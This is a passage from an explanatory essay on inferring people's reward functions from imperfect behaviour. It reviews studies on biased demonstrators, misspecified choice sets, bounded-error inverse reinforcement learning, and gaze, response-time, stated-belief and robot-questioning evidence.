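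A driving simulation shows how this happens. A car has to merge into traffic, and its driver has one of four possible reward functions. An observer who identified the right one with certainty would gain ln 4, or about 1.39, nats of information.

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Information gained about the reward | Similarity of a separately estimated reward to the true one (1 is a perfect match) |
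|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.35 |

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever her reward function, so the observer learns almost nothing about it. A driver who plans fewer steps ahead leaves the road to overtake the car in front if she cares enough about speed, and merges normally if she cares less.

The advantage disappears if the observer mistakes the bias for noise. When he assumed the Boltzmann rule for people with other biases, his conclusions could be worse than his initial guess. When he knew the kind of bias and was wrong only about its strength, he did much better in many cases than with the Boltzmann rule. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness did less harm than assuming noise. This supports Hong and colleagues' view that an imperfect psychological model is worth having, although all the biased people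 in these tests were simulated.

### Mistaking what someone considered

The observer may also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger pack will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

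They tested such errors on four grids containing patches of lava, where a simulated person demonstrated the best route she had considered. The robot inferred her reward function from that route and then chose a route of its own. Regret is how much worse the robot's route was than the one it would have chosen if it had known which routes she had considered. Each row of the table covers 24 cases.

| Options the robot thinks she considered | Whether she considered the best option | Average regret |
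|---|---|---|
| Only some of those she did | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of those she did, and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of those she did, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of those she did, and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of those she did, and others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical error did no harm. The figure of 2.06 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set and each mix-up of two sets is as likely as the reverse.

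These disasters occur when the person's choice is the worst among the options the observer considers. Suppose the driver knows of only two routes, over the ice or through a flood, and picks the ice because it is safer. If the observer thinks she could also have taken the side road or a bridge, both safer than the ice, and leaves out the flood, he will conclude that she likes danger. If he had included the flood, he could at least have inferred that she avoids the worst route.

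Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people considered many options. That advice wouldn't help with the peanuts, because the shopper considered only one pack and the robot went wrong by assuming the shopper had considered another too.

### Limits on error instead of a model of error

Recent work tries to do without a detailed model of how people go wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the observer knows a limit on how far each of several people falls short of the best possible behaviour. The observer keeps every reward function under which each person stays within their limit.

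Suppose going round is better than crossing by *x* for every driver, where *x* may be negative. One driver crosses 36% of the time, and the observer knows that she loses at most 0.5 on average by not always taking the better road. If *x* is positive, she loses 0.36*x*, so *x* is at most 1.4. If *x* is negative, she loses 0.64|*x*|, so *x* is at least −0.78. A more careful driver crosses 5% of the time and loses at most 0.1, which raises the lower bound to −0.11. The observer still can't rule out that the roads are equally good, but he now knows that crossing is better by at most 0.11.

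Adding people can only shrink the set of possible reward functions, and the set contains the true one if the limits are correct. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink to the right answer even if nobody in the group behaves almost optimally, provided their behaviour is varied enough and some people come close to their limits. They also construct cases where two standard methods keep a fixed error while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tested in experiments on a grid and in fine-tuning a language model.

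The limits are still assumptions about how badly people choose. If the observer thought the first driver lost at most 0.1, he would conclude that *x* was no more than 0.28 and exclude the true value of 0.7. He would need evidence other than her crossings to justify the limit, because how much she loses depends on the *x* he is trying to infer.

### Predictions that don't need the right reward

An observer can predict how a toll would affect the driver without identifying her reward, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues found other predictions of this kind. Some of these predictions can be correct even when the assumed model is wrong. Suppose the garage charges a fee worth 1 to the driver as soon as she stops. Her log-odds of stopping fall from 1 to 0 whichever row of the table describes her, so an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will still predict the correct fall.

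The observer couldn't predict what the driver would do if the garage let her pay a step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, stopping would still be worth 1 under the rewards in the top row, but 10 under those in the middle row and 91 under those in the bottom row. The delay changes the weight of a reward that the observer never identified, whereas the fee adds a known amount to one immediate reward.

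Fewer predictions are safe when people discount hyperbolically. Suppose the gym surprises members at the door by offering a gift worth 1 to anyone who exercises. Clare and Tom will both exercise half the time. But if the gym advertises the gift in advance, Clare's plan to get fit looks better to her, and she buys a membership 82% of the time instead of 73%. Tom doesn't expect to exercise, so the gift makes no difference to how often he buys a membership.

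## Can gaze, response times or questions settle what choices leave open?

The friend who couldn't tell from Clare's and Tom's behaviour which of them would be better off exercising could ask them. An observer can also track where people look, time their decisions, or point out something they may have missed. Such evidence might distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices. Sceptics reply that interpreting this evidence also requires an assumption, much like the ones the observer hoped to avoid.

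### Where people look

The best-known model of gaze and choice comes from Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*. They asked 39 hungry students to rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then to choose between pairs of the snacks while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. Each student ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial.

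Their *attentional drift-diffusion model* describes a decision as a running tally *x* that starts at zero and changes every millisecond:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \begin{cases} d\,(r_L - \theta\, r_R) + \varepsilon_t & \text{while she looks left} \\ d\,(\theta\, r_L - r_R) + \varepsilon_t & \text{while she looks right} \end{cases}$$

Here *r*_L and *r*_R are the values of the left and right snacks, *d* sets the speed and ε is random noise. She takes the left snack if the tally reaches 1 and the right one if it reaches −1. The weight θ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of whichever snack she isn't looking at. The best fit for the whole group was θ = 0.3, so a snack counted for 30% of its value while the student looked at the other.

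Suppose a shopper values both snacks at 6.5 but spends 70% of the time looking at the left one. On average, the left snack gets a weight of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79 and the right one a weight of 0.51, so her tally drifts left at a rate of 6.5 × 0.28 = 1.82, in units of *d*. Another shopper values the left snack at 7.9 and the right one at 5.1, and looks at both equally, which gives each a weight of 0.65. Her tally also drifts left at 0.65 × 2.8 = 1.82, so the two shoppers choose the left snack about equally often. An observer with an eye-tracker can see that only the first shopper looked at the left snack more, and if he knows θ, he can correct for the effect of gaze. Krajbich and colleagues estimated θ by using the students' ratings as a separate measure of value, so they needed to ask questions as well as track gaze.

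The correction also assumes that looking at a snack makes it count for more, and not that people look longer at what they already prefer. Some of the students' behaviour supports this assumption. They were no more likely to look first at the snack they had rated higher, and students who more often looked left first also chose the left snack more often. But Krajbich and colleagues stressed that their data couldn't establish that gaze affects choice.

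Experiments that control attention are better evidence. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (2017), Tavares, Perona and Rangel manipulated people's attention during visual judgements, which biased their choices as the model predicts. A brain-imaging study, *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, found that looking longer at an option amplified signals of its accumulated value.

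There are also good reasons for preference to guide gaze. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, worked out that to choose well, a person should look at options that seem valuable but whose value is still uncertain.

Krajbich later helped to test his own model in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026), which reanalysed six studies of snack choices. In the model, moving one's gaze from the right snack to the left changes the drift by *d*(1 − θ)(*r*_L + *r*_R). The last look should therefore predict the choice better when a person likes both snacks a lot, but in the data it didn't. The model also implies that people who pick the snack they rated lower will usually have spent especially long looking at it, but the extra time people spent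 looking at the chosen snack was about the same whether or not the choice matched their ratings.

Zylberberg and colleagues considered another explanation, that people make up their minds and then look at their choice while their hand is still moving to the key. This would explain why the last look predicts the choice, and why people became even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after they pressed the key. But it can't explain why, in trials with two or three looks, a longer first look made people more likely to choose that snack. None of the models they tested, including one that combined both explanations, fitted all the data. They also cited a meta-analysis in which directing people's attention typically moved choices by only 2–4% from an even split, which is hard to reconcile with a 70% discount on the value of the option people aren't looking at.

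If the shopper looked mostly at the left snack because she had already chosen it, correcting for her gaze would lead the observer to conclude that she valued the two snacks equally when she preferred the left one. Gaze also doesn't always show what someone notices. In one of the maze experiments, participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and were still more aware of some obstacles than others.

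### How long they take

People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this regularity to recover preferences from inconsistent choices. They assume that the difference in value between two options varies from one occasion to the next, and they define a person's preference by the average difference. Choice frequencies show how often the difference favours each option but not by how much, so we can learn nothing about the average from them without further assumptions.

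Let *P*(*x*, *t*) be the share of all occasions on which she has chosen *x* by time *t*. If larger differences always lead to faster decisions, and the relation between size and speed is the same for both options, then she prefers *x* to *y* whenever

$$P(x, t) \ge P(y, t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Two drivers who both cross the ice on 60% of mornings show how this works. (The theorem assumes that values vary continuously, but two values each are enough to see the idea.)

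| | Keen driver | Reluctant driver |
|---|---|---|
| On 60% of mornings, crossing is better by | 3 | 1 |
| On 40% of mornings, going round is better by | 1 | 3 |
| Average advantage of crossing | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Has chosen to cross within 1 second | 60% | 0% |
| Has chosen to go round within 1 second | 0% | 40% |
| Has chosen to cross within 3 seconds | 60% | 60% |
| Has chosen to go round within 3 seconds | 40% | 40% |

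Both drivers take one second when the difference is 3 and three seconds when it is 1. The observer can conclude that the keen driver prefers crossing, because her decisions to cross outnumber her decisions to go round at every point. He can't conclude anything about the reluctant driver, because going round is ahead after one second and crossing is ahead after three. He knows only that her quick decisions involve larger differences, not how much larger. If the difference were 1.2 instead of 3 on the mornings when she goes round quickly, crossing would be better for her on average, by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.12.

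In a 2018 draft of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone who can have $1 for certain or a one in twenty chance of $20, and whose taste for risk varies from day to day. She takes the certain dollar 60% of the time, but she wants the gamble much more strongly on the days when she prefers it, and its average value to her is slightly higher. An analyst who relied on how often she chose each option, and assumed that her variation was symmetric, as most standard models do, would wrongly conclude that she prefers the certain dollar. Response times would prevent this mistake but wouldn't reveal her preference, because she chooses the gamble more often among her fastest choices and the certain dollar more often overall.

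Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, report that in one earlier dataset, slightly more than 60% of the inconsistent choices passed the test and so revealed a preference. They also extend the method to choices distorted by a default. In an experiment on willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19, 34.2% of participants declined when the default was no appointment and 30.3% when the default was to receive the vaccine. To estimate how many would decline without a default, Benkert and colleagues assumed that a truly indifferent person would choose equally quickly whichever option the default favoured. Their estimate was 33.8%, close to the 33.5% who declined among participants given no default. Averaging the rates under the two defaults gives 32.3%. The method's accuracy was partly luck, since it came closest in only 57% of repeated resamples of the data, but each alternative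 came closest in less than a quarter of them.

Speed can also reflect how simple a choice is. Benkert and colleagues mention a well-known example in which someone chooses between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar. She decides at once because the comparison is easy, not because she cares much about the dollar.

The driver who hasn't noticed the ice is a harder case. She crosses without hesitating because in her construal the road is clear, and an observer who timed her would infer a strong preference for crossing. The gloomy driver's speed is also ambiguous, because it depends on *g* − *pL*, which combines what she wants with what she believes. Response times can help separate a person's average preference from noise, but by themselves they can't separate that preference into value, belief and attention.

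A model published in August 2026 uses timing for a different purpose. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, studied 400 older adults who described aloud how they would walk round a supermarket to collect ingredients. For each action *a* in state *s*, with accompanying speech and pauses *e*, the model multiplies two probabilities:

$$\pi_\eta(a \mid s) \times F_\theta(e \mid s, a)$$

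The parameter η measures how closely a participant's choices follow the values of the available actions, like β in the Boltzmann rule. The effort parameters θ measure how long the participant speaks, how much they say, how many turns the conversation takes and how long they pause, compared with what is normal for a route of that length. Two people who take the same route can therefore have different effort parameters. In simulations, the method recovered each parameter with little interference from the others. Adding the parameters to the task's usual score also improved the detection of cognitive impairment in participants whose data had not been used to fit the model.

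This separates action from effort but doesn't reveal anyone's preferences, because Kang and colleagues give every participant the same reward function. It has a bonus for each item on the list and a small penalty for each step, so a participant who wandered because she enjoyed browsing would seem to choose badly. Her pauses couldn't correct this, since the model estimates η from actions alone. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can infer value from response times only because they assume that the same hidden difference in value drives both choices and response times.

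### What they say

Manski's solution for the ultimatum game was to ask proposers how likely they thought each offer was to succeed. More generally, he argued that economists should ask people for their expectations as probabilities and combine the answers with data on choices. For the gloomy driver, a single answer could be enough. If she says the chance of a crash is 40%, the observer can work out her loss from her crossing rate, without fining her or setting her a driving game.

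Knowing someone's beliefs doesn't always reveal their values, however. Two of Manski's selfish proposers and two of his fair ones offer half. There are only three possible beliefs, so at least one of these selfish proposers must share a belief with one of the fair ones. If a proposer offered half and truthfully reported that belief, an observer still couldn't tell whether the proposer was selfish or fair.

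The observer also has to assume that people act on the beliefs they state. The college tennis players named overly aggressive targets but served closer to the best ones, which suggests that people don't always do so. Checking stated probabilities against what happens doesn't show whether people believe them, since a driver can sincerely hold a false belief. Paying people for accurate answers encourages honesty, but it also turns the answer into a bet. If money matters more to Jane when it rains, she may overstate the chance of rain for the same reason that her other bets exaggerated how likely she thought it was.

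Asking someone about a risk can hide whether she noticed it, because the question may prompt an estimate she didn't have when she acted. A driver who missed the ice had no estimate of the risk when she crossed. If the observer asks her about it afterwards, she may think for a moment and say 10%. He would then wrongly conclude that she knew the risk and didn't much mind ending up in the ditch. He would do better to ask first what she remembers seeing, without mentioning ice.

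Answers about feelings are harder to interpret than stated probabilities, because the scale has no fixed meaning. Surveys find that reported happiness rises more slowly as income increases, and many economists take this as evidence that each extra dollar adds less happiness than the last. But people might instead produce this pattern by using the scale in a way that compresses differences at the top. Benkert and colleagues examined the question using the response times of 3,743 people who said whether they were rather happy or rather unhappy. They clearly rejected the hypothesis that each extra dollar adds more happiness than the last, and couldn't reject the hypothesis that it adds less. Their test assumes that equally happy people answer equally quickly whatever their income.

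### Directing attention

An observer can point something out and see whether someone's behaviour changes, instead of asking what she noticed. Merker and colleagues developed a way for a robot to choose what to point out. Since only the product of attention and reward weight affects behaviour, the robot can't tell whether someone isn't paying attention to the laptop or doesn't care about it. Either way, the distance between the cup and the laptop will vary a lot between demonstrations, while anything she is actively controlling, such as the tilt of the cup, will stay fairly constant.

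To judge how much variation is a lot, Merker and colleagues simulated people attending to each possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied in samples of ten demonstrations when it was attended to and when it wasn't. Given a real person's demonstrations, the robot finds the combination of neglected features that best explains the variation. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with this in mind. When learning from the new demonstrations, it assumes that the person paid close attention to the laptop and little to anything else, and it assumes the reverse for the original ones.

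People don't care about most features of a scene, but those features vary too. Merker and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.2, first remove any that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This spares people pointless questions, but it also builds in an assumption about what people normally want. If someone had an unusual preference about the fork on the table, the robot would never ask about it.

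In the main simulations, a robot arm had to carry coffee across a table while keeping the cup upright and close to the table, and staying away from a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these goals, then up to five more. Whichever single goal she had neglected, asking about the feature that the robot had identified worked better than asking about random features, and almost as well as if the robot had already known what she had neglected. The advantage persisted when she had neglected two goals, though its size varied. The method also did at least as well as random questions after the researchers added four irrelevant objects.

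Ignoring a goal didn't always do much harm. When the teacher ignored the cup's height above the table, the paths that served her other three goals often kept the cup low anyway.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without explanation, first showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two features in every condition. The table shows how much these demonstrations improved the paths the robot chose, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst paths.

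| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed the path it would take | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |
| Named the feature, but learned as if attention had been equal throughout | −0.017 |

The explanation helped only when the robot also assumed that people had followed it. When the researchers made the same assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. They argue that the assumption is justified only when the robot has named a feature, and some evidence supports this. Almost all participants said that they had emphasised the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features, but after seeing the robot's path they often misjudged which feature was the problem. Naming the feature didn't measurably reduce their workload, and only five of the 12 preferred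 it, as many as preferred to see the path.

The study tested only part of the method. The robot always named the right feature, and its initial demonstrations were a fixed set that the participants hadn't given, so it never had to detect what they themselves had neglected. The researchers also told participants all four goals at the start and reminded them before each condition, which was sensible for studying attention but ruled out genuine indifference. The results can't show whether the robot would recognise someone who didn't care about the laptop. Such a person might still keep the cup away from the laptop once the robot had mentioned it, because she assumed the robot needed to learn that. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask people whether the feature matters to them.

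### What each measure assumes

A sceptic can treat gaze, response times and answers to questions as more behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, which returns the driver's actions whatever she wants, could also return her eye movements, pauses and answers, so every reward function would still fit. To rule any out, the observer needs an assumption that connects what he measures to what he wants to know.

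| Evidence | What it might separate | Bridging assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Attention from value | Looking at an option makes it count for more by a known amount, and any effect of preference on gaze is also known |
| Response time | Average preference from noise | Larger differences in value lead to faster choices, in the same way for both options |
| Stated probability | Belief from value | She acts on the probability she states |
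| Behaviour after a request | Neglect from indifference | The request changes what she attends to but not what she wants |

The assumption about response times is the weakest of these, since it doesn't require a formula for how speed depends on value. It also has the most support, because many experiments have found that people judge which of two numbers is larger, for example, more quickly when the numbers are further apart. But it doesn't help separate value from belief and attention, which is the main problem. Gaze could help with that, but the assumption it needs is in doubt, at least in the form Krajbich and colleagues first gave it.

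Stated beliefs seem more useful, because they can improve an inference even when they are inaccurate. Suppose the gloomy driver acts on a 40% chance of a crash but tells the observer 30%. Since *pL* is 2, the observer will estimate her loss at 6.7 instead of 5, which is much closer to the truth than the 20 he would get by assuming rational expectations. He would do worse by believing her only if she stated a chance below the true 10%.

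The observer also needs only a modest assumption to infer from a request for attention whether she cares at all. Merker and colleagues' results show that any more precise inference can depend heavily on the attention he assumes she paid afterwards.

Researchers can test most of these assumptions in settings where they have good independent evidence of what people want, such as games with cash prizes. They then have to assume that the results carry over to icy roads, but that is a more ordinary scientific risk than choosing a planner with no evidence. Several measures together are also harder to explain away than one. If a driver crosses without slowing down, never looks at the ice and says afterwards that the road was clear, she probably didn't notice the ice. A researcher who believes instead that the driver loves driving on ice has to explain why she didn't look at it and why she would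 lie.

Some of the remaining assumptions are reasonable but normative, so no such test could show whether they are right, however accurate its measurements. For example, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat the average of a person's changing valuations as her preference, and Benkert and colleagues treat the choice people make without a default as the undistorted one.
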